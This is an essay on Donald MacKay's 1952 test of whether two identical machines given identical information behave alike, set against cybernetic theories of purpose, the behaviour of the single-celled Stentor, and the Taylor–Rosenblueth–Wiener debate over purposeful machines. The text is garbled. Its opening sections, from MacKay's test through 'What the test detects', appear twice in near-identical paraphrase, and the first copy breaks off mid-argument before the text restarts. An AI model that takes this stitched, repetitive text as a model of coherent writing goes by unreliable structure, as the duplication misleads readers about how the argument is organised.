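# Must a deterministic machine repeat itself? Identical inputs, identical behaviour and the test for purposive artefacts

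## MacKay's test of two identical machines

A deterministic machine's present condition and the outside influences on it together fix what it does next. This is desirable in most machines, but in debates about minds people have often counted it against them, arguing that a creature with its own purposes would not always respond the same way to the same circumstances. In November 1952 Donald MacKay, a physicist at King's College London, described a test for whether a mechanism that looks purposeful is deterministic. If two identical copies, given identical information, "would at all times be found acting in exactly the same way", the design is deterministic.

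MacKay (1953) stated the test in a single sentence of *From Mechanism to Mind*, then turned to mechanisms that would not behave this way. The test depends on assumptions about what makes two machines the same and what anyone could learn by watching them. It also depends on an assumption about people, which MacKay mentioned but did not defend.

MacKay was thirty at the time. He came from Caithness, took a physics degree at St Andrews in 1943 and then served three years with the Admiralty, according to DeLashmutt's *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay*, a short biography written for the Gifford Lectures. His war work was on radar and automatic control. *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922-1987)* (Haas, 1992) quotes him recalling the design of artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors, and of circuits that gave "goal-directed guidance for ships, aircraft, missiles and the like". He therefore knew goal-seeking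 mechanisms from practical experience. At King's in the late 1940s he built a small learning machine that adjusted its own behaviour until it could drop ball-bearings on a target, according to *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023). He also belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining group of young scientists interested in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), whose members included Alan Turing.

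MacKay read his paper on 17 November 1952 at Caxton Hall, Westminster, to a meeting of the Victoria Institute chaired by the theoretical chemist Charles Coulson. In 1865 the Institute's founders had proposed a society of professed Christians to defend revealed truth against "science, falsely so called". MacKay (1965), in *The Recovery of Harmony*, later described the Institute as "founded in a day of battle". He was a committed Christian, but he told the meeting that any attempt to protect human dignity by hunting for things artefacts could never do was "misguided and foredoomed". His test of two identical machines is easy to mistake for such an attempt.

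### From the thermostat to the reasoning artefact

MacKay avoided the word "machine" because, he complained, it had come to mean a servile mechanism that carries out its designer's purposes and "more or less by definition" has no power to form purposes of its own. With that meaning, the word itself settles the question of whether a machine can have purposes. He wrote "artefact" instead, meaning any artificial construct. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, finds the same caution in MacKay's article of the previous year, "Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts", which used "mindlike" and "artefacts" instead of "mentality" and "machines" to keep the discussion on matters where evidence could count.

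MacKay's first example was a thermostat controlling an electric heater in a room. When the mercury in the thermometer reaches a preset level, it pushes open a switch and cuts off the heat. When the room cools a little below that temperature, the mercury falls and closes the switch again. If someone raises the preset level, the heater comes on at once and stays on until the room settles at the new temperature. MacKay wrote that the system behaves as if it were trying to resist changes in temperature. Its goal is a match between the mercury level and the preset level, and any mismatch triggers activity that reduces it.

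Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback. MacKay called a system "goal-seeking" if it works this way, with the measured distance from a goal driving action that reduces the distance. In the earlier article, as Norman reports, MacKay required only two components, an evaluator to register how things stand (the thermometer) and an effector to change them (the heater's switch). A self-guided missile has the same two, with a calculator in between. Its receptors register how far it is from the target, and the calculator works out what step to try next and steers the missile accordingly, so it can follow a target through evasive turns that nobody planned for. MacKay said that the principle would serve wherever a mechanism has to act "as if it had a purpose". The "as if" is deliberate. Purposive behaviour is behaviour directed at an end, and authors disagree about whether goal-seeking is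 enough for it.

Neither a thermostat nor a missile reasons, so MacKay still had to explain how a machine could. Electrical quantities in a missile's calculator stand for distances and speeds, and he pointed out that they can stand for abstract ideas too. Each fact is given a code number made up of 1s and 0s, and each digit answers one of a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, as in the game of twenty questions. Drawing conclusions from the facts then becomes arithmetic on the numbers. For example, if the first digit records whether it is raining, the second whether the window is open, and the third whether rain is coming in, then the third digit is the product of the first two, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. An ordinary calculating circuit can do that multiplication, and a large enough one can chain together any number of such steps.

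MacKay thought an artefact with both abilities could carry on "active, responsive and apparently purposive interaction" with its surroundings. Those surroundings might include a person, as long as the code could handle the subject. He gave chess as an example, citing a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon. But he wrote that the artefact is still deterministic, however flexible its responses, and that comparing two identical specimens would show this.

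### What the test detects

The *internal state* of a system is everything inside it at a given moment, including memory, that affects what it will do next. MacKay's thermostat shows why the term is needed. Its switch opens at the preset temperature but closes only when the room has cooled a little below it, so within a narrow band of temperatures the heater may be either on or off. It is on if the room is warming and off if the room is cooling. An observer can tell which from the position of the switch, but not from the thermometer reading. *Input* is anything outside the system that affects it, whether or not an observer has recorded it, so a knock that jolts the switch is an input, just as the warmth of the room is.

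A machine is *deterministic* if its internal state and input together fix both its output and its next state, which is also the formal definition in automata theory. If they fix only the probabilities, as the weighting of a loaded die does, the machine is stochastic. Determinism in this sense is a property of a particular machine, so a machine can be deterministic in a world full of chance events as long as those events do not affect its working parts. *Agency* is the capacity to act on one's own goals or reasons. Whether it requires some indeterminism is disputed.

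MacKay's test is for determinism and does not show whether a machine has a purpose. Before introducing it, he had already accepted that a deterministic artefact could deal with the world in an "apparently purposive" way. Two identical missiles that receive the same echoes from two targets making the same turns would swerve together, but each would be chasing its target just as it would alone. Two roulette wheels will soon give different results, although no one thinks a roulette wheel has aims.

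One of the written contributions to the discussion makes the separation clearer, I think without meaning to.

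## MacKay's test of two identical machines

A deterministic machine's current state and external inputs together determine what it does next. This is desirable in most machines, such as calculators, but in debates about minds people have often treated it as a shortcoming, arguing that a creature with purposes of its own would not respond the same way every time the same circumstances recurred. In November 1952 Donald MacKay, a physicist at King's College London, described a test of whether a mechanism that appears purposeful is deterministic. If two identical copies given identical information "would at all times be found acting in exactly the same way", the design is deterministic.

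MacKay (1953) stated the test in a single sentence of *From Mechanism to Mind*, then turned to mechanisms that would not behave this way. The test depends on assumptions about what makes two machines the same and what anyone could learn by watching them. It also depends on an assumption about people, which MacKay mentioned but did not defend.

He was thirty at the time. He came from Caithness, in the far north of Scotland, took a physics degree at St Andrews in 1943 and then served three years with the Admiralty, according to DeLashmutt's short biography for the Gifford Lectures, *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay*. His war work was on radar and automatic control. Haas (1992), in *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922-1987)*, quotes him recalling the design of artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors, and of circuits that gave "goal-directed guidance for ships, aircraft, missiles and the like". So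 MacKay had worked with the kind of goal-seeking mechanisms he talked about. At King's in the late 1940s he built a small learning machine that adjusted its own behaviour until it could drop ball-bearings on a target, according to Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*. He also belonged, as did Alan Turing, to the Ratio Club, a London dining group of young scientists interested in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines).

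MacKay read his paper to a meeting of the Victoria Institute at Caxton Hall, Westminster, on 17 November 1952, with the theoretical chemist Charles Coulson in the chair. In 1865 the Institute's founders had proposed a society of professed Christians to defend revealed truth against "science, falsely so called". MacKay (1965), in *The Recovery of Harmony*, described it as "founded in a day of battle". He was a committed Christian himself, and he told the meeting that any attempt to protect human dignity by hunting for limits to the powers of artefacts was "misguided and foredoomed". His test can easily be mistaken for such an attempt.

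### From the thermostat to the reasoning artefact

MacKay avoided the word "machine" because, he said, it had come to mean a servile mechanism that carries out its designer's purposes and "more or less by definition" has no power to form its own. Under that definition, the answer to whether a machine can have purposes of its own is already no. He wrote "artefact" instead, meaning any artificial construct. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, finds that MacKay had shown the same caution a year earlier in "Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts", where using "mindlike" and "artefacts" instead of "mentality" and "machines" kept the discussion on matters where evidence could count.

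MacKay's first example was a thermostat controlling an electric heater in a room. When the mercury in the thermometer reaches a preset level, it pushes open a switch and turns off the heater. When the room cools a little, the mercury falls and the switch closes. If someone raises the preset level, the heater comes on at once and stays on until the room settles at the new temperature. MacKay wrote that the system behaves as if it were trying to resist changes in temperature. Its goal is to match the mercury level to the preset level, and any mismatch sets off activity that reduces it.

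Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback, and MacKay called a system "goal-seeking" if its measured distance from a goal drives action that reduces the distance. In the earlier article, as Norman reports, MacKay required only two components, an evaluator to register the current state (the thermometer) and an effector to change it (the heater's switch). A self-guided missile has the same two, with a calculator in between. Its receptors register how far it is from the target, the calculator works out what step to try next, and the result steers the missile. The missile can therefore follow a target through evasive turns that nobody planned for. MacKay said that the principle would work wherever a mechanism has to act "as if it had a purpose". The "as if" matters because authors disagree on whether goal-seeking is enough to make behaviour purposive, that is, directed at an end.

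Neither a thermostat nor a missile reasons, so MacKay had to add a way for a machine to do so. Inside a missile's calculator, electrical quantities stand for distances and speeds, and he pointed out that they can stand for abstract ideas too. Each fact is given a code number in which every digit is a 1 or a 0, the answer to one of a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, as in the game of twenty questions. Drawing conclusions from the facts then becomes arithmetic on the numbers. For example, if the first digit records whether it is raining, the second whether the window is open, and the third whether rain is coming in, then the third digit is the product of the first two, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. An ordinary calculating circuit can do this multiplication, and a large enough one can chain together any number of such steps.

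MacKay thought that an artefact with both abilities could carry on "active, responsive and apparently purposive interaction" with its surroundings. These might include a person, provided that the code could handle the subject, and he gave chess as an example, citing a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon. But he added that the artefact is still deterministic, however flexible its responses, and that comparing two identical specimens would show this.

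### What the test detects

The *internal state* of a system is everything inside it at a given moment that affects what it will do next, including memory. MacKay's thermostat shows why the notion is necessary. Its switch opens at the preset temperature but closes only when the room has cooled a little below it. Between those two temperatures, the heater is on if the room is warming up and off if it is cooling down, so an observer can tell whether it is on from the position of the switch but not from the temperature alone. *Input* is anything outside the system that affects it, whether or not an observer has recorded it. Both the warmth of the room and a knock that jolts the switch are inputs.

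In these terms, a machine is *deterministic* if its internal state and its input together fix both its output and its next state, which is also how automata theorists define it formally. If the state and input fix only the probabilities, as the weighting of a loaded die does, the machine is *stochastic*. Determinism in this sense is a property of a particular machine, so a machine can be deterministic in a world with chance events, as long as those events do not disturb its working parts. *Agency* is the capacity to act on one's own goals or reasons. Whether it needs some indeterminism is in dispute.

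MacKay's test is for determinism and does not show whether a machine has a purpose. Before introducing it, he had already granted that a deterministic artefact has "apparently purposive" dealings with the world. If two identical missiles received the same echoes from two targets making the same turns, they would swerve together, but each would still be chasing its own target. Two roulette wheels, which nobody thinks have aims, will soon give different results.

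In a written comment on the paper, H. Martyn Cundy objected that these machines can only seek a goal that someone has chosen for them or, with a random element, one of several such goals, so any purpose they display comes from their human maker. No result of the test bears on this objection, because two artefacts could behave differently and still be pursuing goals that somebody had installed. Cundy added that one might as well record all the sense-impressions of a person's life and play them back. MacKay replied that behaviour includes dialogue, and that Cundy would be disappointed to put a question to the artefact and hear a recorded answer to a different one. This answers the point about recording but hardly addresses the objection about pre-chosen goals. On that, MacKay had only the claim, made in the paper and resting on his earlier articles, that an artefact could "form and change its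 own purposes".

Why, then, did determinism bother him? The part of the paper that follows the test has the title "The escape from determinacy", and the gain he looked for there was likeness to a person. A limited amount of indeterminacy would "enhance its resemblance to a normal imaginative human being". He had held something of the kind for two years. Summarising a talk of November 1950, MacKay, in *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, credited randomness with the "interest and creativeness" of an artificial personality, and described choices that are "statistically reasonable yet individually unpredictable in principle". Over many occasions, that is, the choices would make sense, though nobody could say beforehand which one would come next. In the published article, in a passage that Norman quotes, he traced what was interesting about his artefact to a combination of goal-directed activity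 and "reasonable indeterminacy". The artefact of the test has the goals without the indeterminacy. (In 1952 he also sketched a mechanism built from the other end, which starts out acting more or less at random and acquires purpose as it learns.)

Another commentator, O. R. Barclay, thought that this established less than it seemed to. He said that an artefact with some indeterminacy shows only freedom from logical constraint, which is one negative aspect of free will. MacKay conceded that observable evidence could never compel anyone to credit an artefact with free will, but added that the same was true of another human being. He was claiming only a resemblance in behaviour, not a proof of freedom.

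MacKay qualified the test in two ways. On whether two identical people with identical information would also act alike, he wrote that the reader "may have his own views as to the extent", but "it is at least commonly supposed to be false". He also wrote that the statement is "certainly not necessarily true of all conceivable artefacts". In the remark about people, MacKay is reporting an opinion, and he cites no experiment for it. The nearest he comes to evidence is a later aside that the physiology of his day gave little encouragement to the idea that a brain's course is predictable, even in principle, for any appreciable time. But showing that a brain is unpredictable is different from showing that two identical brains would behave differently. The remark about artefacts is better supported, because a designer can make it true by including a random element, though it too is only a claim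 about what is possible. Together, the two remarks make the test a poor way to distinguish people from artefacts, since some artefacts would behave differently from their duplicates and MacKay hasn't shown that people would.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the reasoning that surrounds the test goes like this:

1. Two artefacts have the same construction and are in the same internal state.
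2. Both receive the same information.
3. They behave in the same way at all times.
4. Therefore the design is deterministic.
5. Therefore it is unlike a person.

MacKay states most of this nearly outright. The common opinion suggests the conclusion about persons, but he commits himself only to the mild version, that a deterministic artefact resembles an imaginative human being less than it might. A reader can accept one step of the argument without accepting the next.

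MacKay writes of "identical artefacts" without mentioning their state. Two thermostats off the same production line, in two rooms at the same temperature, can have one heater on and the other off if that temperature lies between their switching points. If "identical" means only "of the same make", then a deterministic design can fail the test. He very probably meant more than that, since elsewhere in the paper he says that complete knowledge of an artefact's "momentary state" would let someone reproduce its personality in a new mechanism. A similar problem arises with the inputs, because things other than the information an experimenter supplies can affect the artefact, such as a flicker in the mains voltage.

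Nobody can check that two machines agree "at all times", and MacKay was not reporting a trial. He could state the result in advance because he knew the design. Someone who watched two sealed machines for an afternoon could not be as sure, because the machines could agree perfectly throughout and still contain a chance element that had not yet made a difference.

The last inference relies most on outside assumptions. It requires that people in the same state, with the same input, would sometimes act differently, which MacKay left as a common supposition. It also requires that this difference matters. On that point, he was less attached to indeterminacy than his enthusiasm for random elements might suggest. He judged responsibility by whether an act came from a decision, whatever its physical causes, and Coghill classes him as a compatibilist, someone who holds that an action can be both free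 and determined.

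## Why repetition was held to separate machines from purposive beings

MacKay reported the common opinion that people would fail his test, but gave no reasons for it. Other writers had given reasons for a similar view. Some pointed out that living things meet one stimulus with several different responses. Others said that a machine only carries out its maker's purposes, and so never has occasion to do anything except what the maker arranged. According to the Oxford English Dictionary, uniformity was also part of what people meant when they likened someone to a machine. These points need separate answers, although they are easily merged into the single thought that a machine always does the same thing because it has no say in what it does. The reply that the founders of cybernetics published in 1943 deals well with the varied responses of living things but barely addresses the objection about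 the maker's purposes.

### One stimulus, several responses

At the start of the twentieth century the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained the movements of simple organisms by "tropisms". Botanists had used the idea for plants that turn their leaves until the light falls on them evenly, and Loeb and his students, as *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* recounts, extended it to algae and animals. On this view, light, gravity, an electric current or a chemical gradient acts unevenly on the body, and the creature moves towards the source or away from it. An observer who knows the force and its direction can therefore work out the movement. Loeb had large hopes for such explanations, and in the opening essay of *The Mechanistic Conception of Life* he asked whether all the phenomena of life might one day be "unequivocally explained in physico-chemical terms".

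Herbert Spencer Jennings, an American zoologist, disagreed with him. His best-known evidence came from *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond creature just visible to the naked eye. It anchors itself to algal debris with a holdfast of mucus and beats its cilia, or fine hairs, to draw food into its mouth. Jennings released carmine, an irritating red powder, around it and described the results in a 1906 book. According to Live Science's *This Brainless, Single-Celled Blob Can Make Complex 'Decisions'*, the cell first bends away from the powder. If that doesn't work, it reverses the beat of its cilia to push the particles off. If they keep coming, it contracts towards its point of attachment, and finally it lets go of the holdfast.

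The behaviour of *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, seemed to be strong evidence for a line between organisms and machines. A doorbell rings each time it is pressed, but a *Stentor* repeatedly exposed to the same powder responds in four different ways. It has no nervous system, so a large brain could not explain the variety. The responses also come in a sensible order, with the most demanding, moving elsewhere, last. It looks very much as if the cell has one goal, to get rid of the powder, and tries one means after another.

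For a long time most people who worked on such cells thought Jennings had got it wrong. In 1967 two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported that they could not reproduce his sequence. But they had been unable to obtain his species and had used a relative, *Stentor coeruleus*, which much prefers swimming to sitting still and swam off whenever the carmine arrived. As behaviourists, they looked for the sources of behaviour in the environment, and Scientific American suggests they may have felt the species didn't matter. A team at Harvard eventually found the right species in a pond on an English golf course.

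Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, confirmed most of what Jennings had described. Carmine rarely provoked their cells, so they switched to polystyrene beads in sodium azide solution, released the mixture in pulses from a fine needle, and filmed the cells through a microscope. Before the first pulse, they saw any of the four responses in only 10 of 70 cases. After it, the cells' behaviour varied. Few went through the whole sequence, and one contracted twenty times after a single pulse, but the responses still tended to follow the same order. All 44 of the cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or altered their cilia beforehand. When a cell showed both a contraction and one of these milder responses, the milder one came first in 40 of 44 cases.

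They also found that about half the cells still attached let go after each contraction, however many times they had already contracted. Jennings had not looked for this. Out of a hundred cells, about fifty would remain after one contraction and twenty-five after two. If each cell has a fixed chance *p* of letting go after any contraction, the fraction remaining after *k* contractions is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The best-fitting curve fell exponentially at a rate of 0.689 per contraction, which makes *p* equal to 1 − e^−0.689, or 0.50, the same chance as a fair coin toss.

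The stimulus apparently does not fix how *Stentor* responds, and the cell may even choose at random. But the experiment never put one cell in the same circumstances twice, because each pulse after the first reached a cell that earlier pulses had already disturbed. Dexter and colleagues timed each pulse to suit the individual cell, waiting until it seemed to be at rest, and they could not rule out that sodium azide was building up in the water. They also found borderline statistical evidence that conditions on the day affected the number of contractions. A rule such as "if the last response failed, try the next one on the list" would produce Jennings's order, and a cash register could follow it. *Stentor* does seem to retain effects of its past. When it learns to ignore a harmless touch, for example, the state of the cell changes in distinct ways, according to *Perspectives on Principles of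 Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*.

The coin toss is harder to explain away, but the evidence for it comes from pooling many cells, most of which the team followed through only one sequence. The curve would look the same if each cell's number of contractions were set in advance, with half the cells having one, a quarter having two, and so on. Once, a single pulse reached two cells and they responded differently. The team offered this as evidence that experimenters weren't unwittingly giving the cells cues. It is weak evidence of chance, since the two cells had different histories.

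Jennings himself did not think the varied responses ruled out a mechanism. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* says that he looked for mechanistic explanations and believed the mechanisms in animals were elaborations of ones already present in simpler organisms. Dexter and colleagues call his experiments evidence for agency, by which they mean "the capacity for cellular decision-making", and contrast this with Loeb's insistence that life was merely physical chemistry. The two descriptions of Jennings's work are compatible if a mechanism can make decisions.

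### The egg that gets there anyway

Embryologists had an argument similar to the one from *Stentor*, but distinct from it. Joseph Needham collected examples in *Chemical Embryology* (1931) to refute them. One writer, whom he does not name in the text, said that nothing is clearer in chemistry and physics than that "identical results follow upon identical causes". The writer added that even a small disturbance will make a chemical or physical experiment fail, whereas a developing egg will survive it. The psychologist William McDougall thought that the embryo "seems to be resolved to acquire a certain form and structure", and that it could overcome very great obstacles to do so. He concluded that mechanical principles could never explain this.

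The unnamed writer starts from identical causes and then, without saying so, describes causes that differ. Somebody disturbs one egg and leaves another alone, and both become chickens. The *Stentor* does the reverse, responding differently to what looks like the same treatment. Both observations count against a crude picture of a machine, but neither shows different results from entirely identical conditions, which is what a determinist would have to worry about.

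Needham's own reply was mostly about method. He granted that it is easier to say that a protozoon seeks the light than to describe a chemical reaction on its illuminated side, but he thought the chemical account was simpler in the long run because it fits with the rest of science. He also denied that a chemist who studies embryos has to hold any opinion on what embryos really are. This left McDougall's point about obstacles largely unanswered. A machine that overcomes obstacles would have been a better reply, and engineers were already building such machines.

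### Orders and the dictionary

The objection that a machine only carries out its maker's instructions is older than electronics. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, could do whatever people knew how to order it to do and had no pretensions to originate anything. Douglas Hartree, who worked on early computers, said much the same in 1950. *Can Machines Think?*, Wolfe Mays's 1952 criticism of Turing, quotes Hartree as saying that "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by the designer and the operator, and that the machine can only "follow these instructions exactly".

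The word "exactly" connects this with repetition. A device that follows its instructions exactly will produce the same answer from the same instructions and data, so repetition came to look like a sign that the device was only following instructions. Turing had said that digital computers could mimic a human computer, meaning a person who does calculations for a living. Mays replied that someone would have to ask the person how the calculations are done, translate the answer into code and put the code into the machine, which would then mimic the person in the same way that a player piano mimics a pianist. He allowed that another machine might do the translating, but somebody would have to program that machine too, and the series ends only with a human being. Martyn Cundy's objection to MacKay, about goals chosen in advance, applies this argument to ends rather than methods.

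Mays also argued from ordinary language. Since he could not easily survey how people used the word "machine", he looked it up in the Oxford English Dictionary, which described a machine as a combination of parts that move mechanically, "as contrasted with a being having life, consciousness and will". The dictionary also applied the word to a person who acts from mere habit or obedience to a rule, without intelligence, or whose actions have "the undeviating precision and uniformity of a machine". The editors mentioned uniformity when defining this sense for people, and assumed that readers already associated it with machines.

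Mays himself gave it little weight. He took the definition to mean that a machine has no private life and "does not indulge in reverie when at its task". If a machine announced that it had toothache, he thought, people would suspect that it had a gramophone record inside. He even suggested replacing the word "machine", with its overtones of clanging metal, with "artifice", much as MacKay preferred "artefact".

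### Purpose as control by error

The cybernetic answer came out of anti-aircraft gunnery. A shell might take twenty seconds to reach an aircraft's height, and by then the aircraft could be two miles further on, so the gunner had to aim at where it would be. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a machine to predict that position. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who had helped them think about feedback, presented the ideas that came out of the project to a small meeting in New York in May 1942 (Malapi-Nelson, 2015, *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*). The three men published them the following year.

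In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only how an object's output relates to its input, not what the object is made of. They defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They called all other active behaviour "purposeless (or random)".

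Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" in their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague, and defended it by pointing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass of water does not order particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. The person selects the purpose, and the movements follow automatically. They considered this a fact of physiology, and thought it explained why experimenters who stimulated the motor regions of the brain had learned so little about voluntary movement. The experimenters were triggering movements without triggering a purpose.

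In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that only some machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun can be fired at random as readily as at a target. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship is purposeful, they said, because reaching the goal is intrinsic to the way it works.

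The torpedo differs because it uses negative feedback, as MacKay's thermostat does. Rosenblueth and colleagues first say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then, a little awkwardly, allow for purposeful behaviour without it. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too fast for any signal from the fly to correct the movement once it has begun. They reconcile the two claims by saying that signals from the goal are necessary at some time, though not always during the act. They reserve "teleological" for behaviour that such signals guide while it is under way.

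"Teleology" was a provocative choice because philosophers had long used the word for explanations by final causes, in which the future chicken somehow draws the egg's development forward. A cause that comes after its effect is hard to reconcile with determinism, and scientists had rejected talk of purpose along with final causes. Malapi-Nelson reads the 1943 paper as a call to revive the final cause, though he adds that it involved no metaphysical force, only the goal at which a system aims. The paper's own wording is more cautious. Purposefulness in this sense is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and teleology "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology". A self-steering torpedo and a clock can both be deterministic, but only the torpedo uses error to control its movement.

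This reverses the older argument, in which unvarying response was a sign that purpose was missing. In this classification, purposeful objects do not behave randomly, and the model of a machine without aims is the roulette wheel, which hardly ever repeats itself.

### A controller and a fixed sequence

A machine can vary its behaviour to reach a goal and still repeat itself perfectly. Suppose a controller has to bring a quantity to 20 and removes half of the remaining distance at each step. If the present value is *x*, the next value is *x* + ½(20 − *x*). Starting from 16, it always goes to 18, 19 and 19.5. Starting from 24, it always goes to 22, 21 and 20.5. After *n* steps, the distance has shrunk by a factor of 2ⁿ. It never reaches zero, but after ten steps from either start it is less than 0.004.

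Every time the controller restarts at 16, it will go to 18, 19 and 19.5 again, because its rule involves no chance and nothing else inside it could change the result.

Now compare a machine that has no information about the goal and runs through a fixed sequence, adding 2, then 1, then 0.5.

| Start | Controller that halves its distance from 20 | Machine that adds 2, then 1, then 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
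| 16 | 18, 19, 19.5 | 18, 19, 19.5 |
| 24 | 22, 21, 20.5 | 26, 27, 27.5 |

If both machines start at 16, nobody could tell them apart. Each repeats exactly, so restarting them there a thousand times would not show which one is seeking a goal. Starting them at 24 shows it at once, because the controller comes down to 20 while the other machine moves away from it.

The word "variation" has been used for two different things. The controller's behaviour varies *across* circumstances, since it rises from 16 and falls from 24. Goal-seeking needs this kind of variation, because a mechanism that moved the same way wherever it started would reach the goal only from starting points that happened to suit those movements. Variation *in identical* circumstances would mean going from 16 to 18 on one run and from 16 to 17 on the next, with nothing different inside or outside the controller. The controller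 never does this, and does not need to in order to reach 20.

A disturbance illustrates the point about the egg. Suppose the controller has reached 19 and somebody knocks it back to 12. It goes to 16, 18, 19 and 19.5, and is soon about where it would have been anyway. The fixed sequence does not recover, so its final value is off by the full size of the knock. The embryologists' unnamed writer was right about one kind of physical system but wrong to think it was the only kind. A small disturbance can ruin some machines, while others can recover from it, and both kinds give identical results from identical causes. If the knock comes at the same moment and with the same force on two runs, the controller will recover by the same steps.

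None of this shows that an egg is a controller. Growing a chicken is much harder than approaching 20, and McDougall might have said that no feedback device could ever do it. But he would then be arguing from complexity, and could no longer rely only on the fact that the embryo gets past obstacles.

A feedback system can also go wrong and still be deterministic. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, corrects too hard and swings wider each time until it misses the light. They compared it with patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The controller also swings wider each time if it corrects by two and a half times its distance from 20 instead of half that distance. From 16 it jumps to 26, then 11, then 33.5. Someone who watched only these jumps might call them erratic,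 but they would occur in the same order on every run.

Jennings's *Stentor* sequence is variation across circumstances, because a cell that has already bent away without success is no longer in its original condition. The coin toss that settles when the cell leaves might be variation in identical circumstances, if further work confirms it. But the cell looked purposive because its mild responses came first and the drastic one last. Randomness in when it leaves makes that sequence less predictable, and it is hard to see how it adds any purpose.

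### Taylor and the missing goal

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, disputed the claim that negative feedback amounts to purpose. The journal *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism in October 1950, followed by a reply from Rosenblueth and Wiener and then a rejoinder from Taylor.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the definitions of behaviour and goal. He noted that if behaviour is any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, then a static object behaves whenever other things move around it, as a milestone would when traffic passes. He also complained that "correlation", the key word in the account of a goal, was undefined. He assumed it had its general sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, rather than the stricter sense of a constant relationship, like that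 between the hands of a clock.

The word is so loose that the definition of purposeful behaviour covers a great deal. A driverless car with a jammed throttle supplies its own energy, so its behaviour is active, and if it hits a wall it has reached a definite correlation with another object, so its behaviour is also purposeful. Rosenblueth and his co-authors could answer that the car receives no signals from the wall and that no error corrects its course, which does exclude it from the class they called teleological. But their theory then depends entirely on negative feedback.

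Taylor also saw a difficulty with negative feedback. He paraphrased it as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it "to oppose whatever it is doing". This paraphrase leaves out the goal. The 1943 definition is in terms of the margin of error relative to a fairly specific goal, so an observer has to find out what that goal is. Taylor doubted that anyone could do this for an inanimate thing without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

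A faulty thermostat illustrates his worry. Its owner sets it to 20 degrees, but a bent contact makes it hold the room steadily at 25. It still resists changes in temperature as well as it ever did. One observer may say that it is seeking 20 and failing, another that it is seeking 25 and succeeding, and nothing in its behaviour favours the first description over the second. We can call it faulty only by referring to what the owner wanted. The controller in the previous example seems to have its goal written into its rule, but that goal may also depend on what a person wanted, since somebody wrote the rule.

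Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper. Their best argument was an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether it was guided by a human driver or by "the appropriate mechanical sense organs and mechanical controls". Either way, the man should expect the car to swerve when he does. They also told Taylor that his criticisms were weaker because he had offered no account of purpose himself.

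Taylor conceded the omission but denied that it weakened his argument. He then explained that purposive behaviour, in his view, involves a desire for something and a belief about how to get it. The human driver wants to hit the man and believes that steering towards him will do it, but the mechanical controls, he held, have neither desires nor beliefs, however well they steer. He also remarked that the cybernetic thesis was more than thirty years old. The American philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed virtually the same one in 1917, with thermostats and the governors of steam engines as examples.

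The car example makes a strong point about prediction but a weaker one about purpose. Two mechanisms can call for the same analysis of their movements although only one of them wants anything, and Taylor was asking about the wanting. But his own account had a weakness, because he did not require people to have their beliefs in mind. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair, and something similar is true of desires. If someone can believe something without thinking about it, the belief starts to look like a readiness to act as though something were so, and a car whose controls steer by a man's position has at least that kind of readiness. Taylor would have needed a further condition, such as consciousness, to exclude the car.

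Neither side needed the driver to be unpredictable. A man's desire and belief may determine what he does as firmly as a control circuit determines what a torpedo does. If the same man drove the same chase again with the same desire and belief, and took every corner as before, his behaviour would fit Taylor's account just as well.

### The reasons that remain

Varied response is therefore no reason to think that purposive beings cannot repeat themselves. It distinguishes organisms from doorbells and player pianos, but not from controllers.

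The objection about the maker still stands, since someone chose 20, and Taylor's doubts lend it some support. Rosenblueth and colleagues began to answer it by distinguishing a clock, which was built for a purpose, from a torpedo, whose own movements aim at something. If they are right, why someone built a thing is a separate question from what it is doing now, and a torpedo may be chasing a ship regardless of who first wanted the ship sunk. Cundy could accept this and still say that the aim belongs to the navy. His objection is about who owns the goal, and varied behaviour does not show that even in people, since someone who took an ambition entirely from a parent might pursue it in endlessly varied ways.

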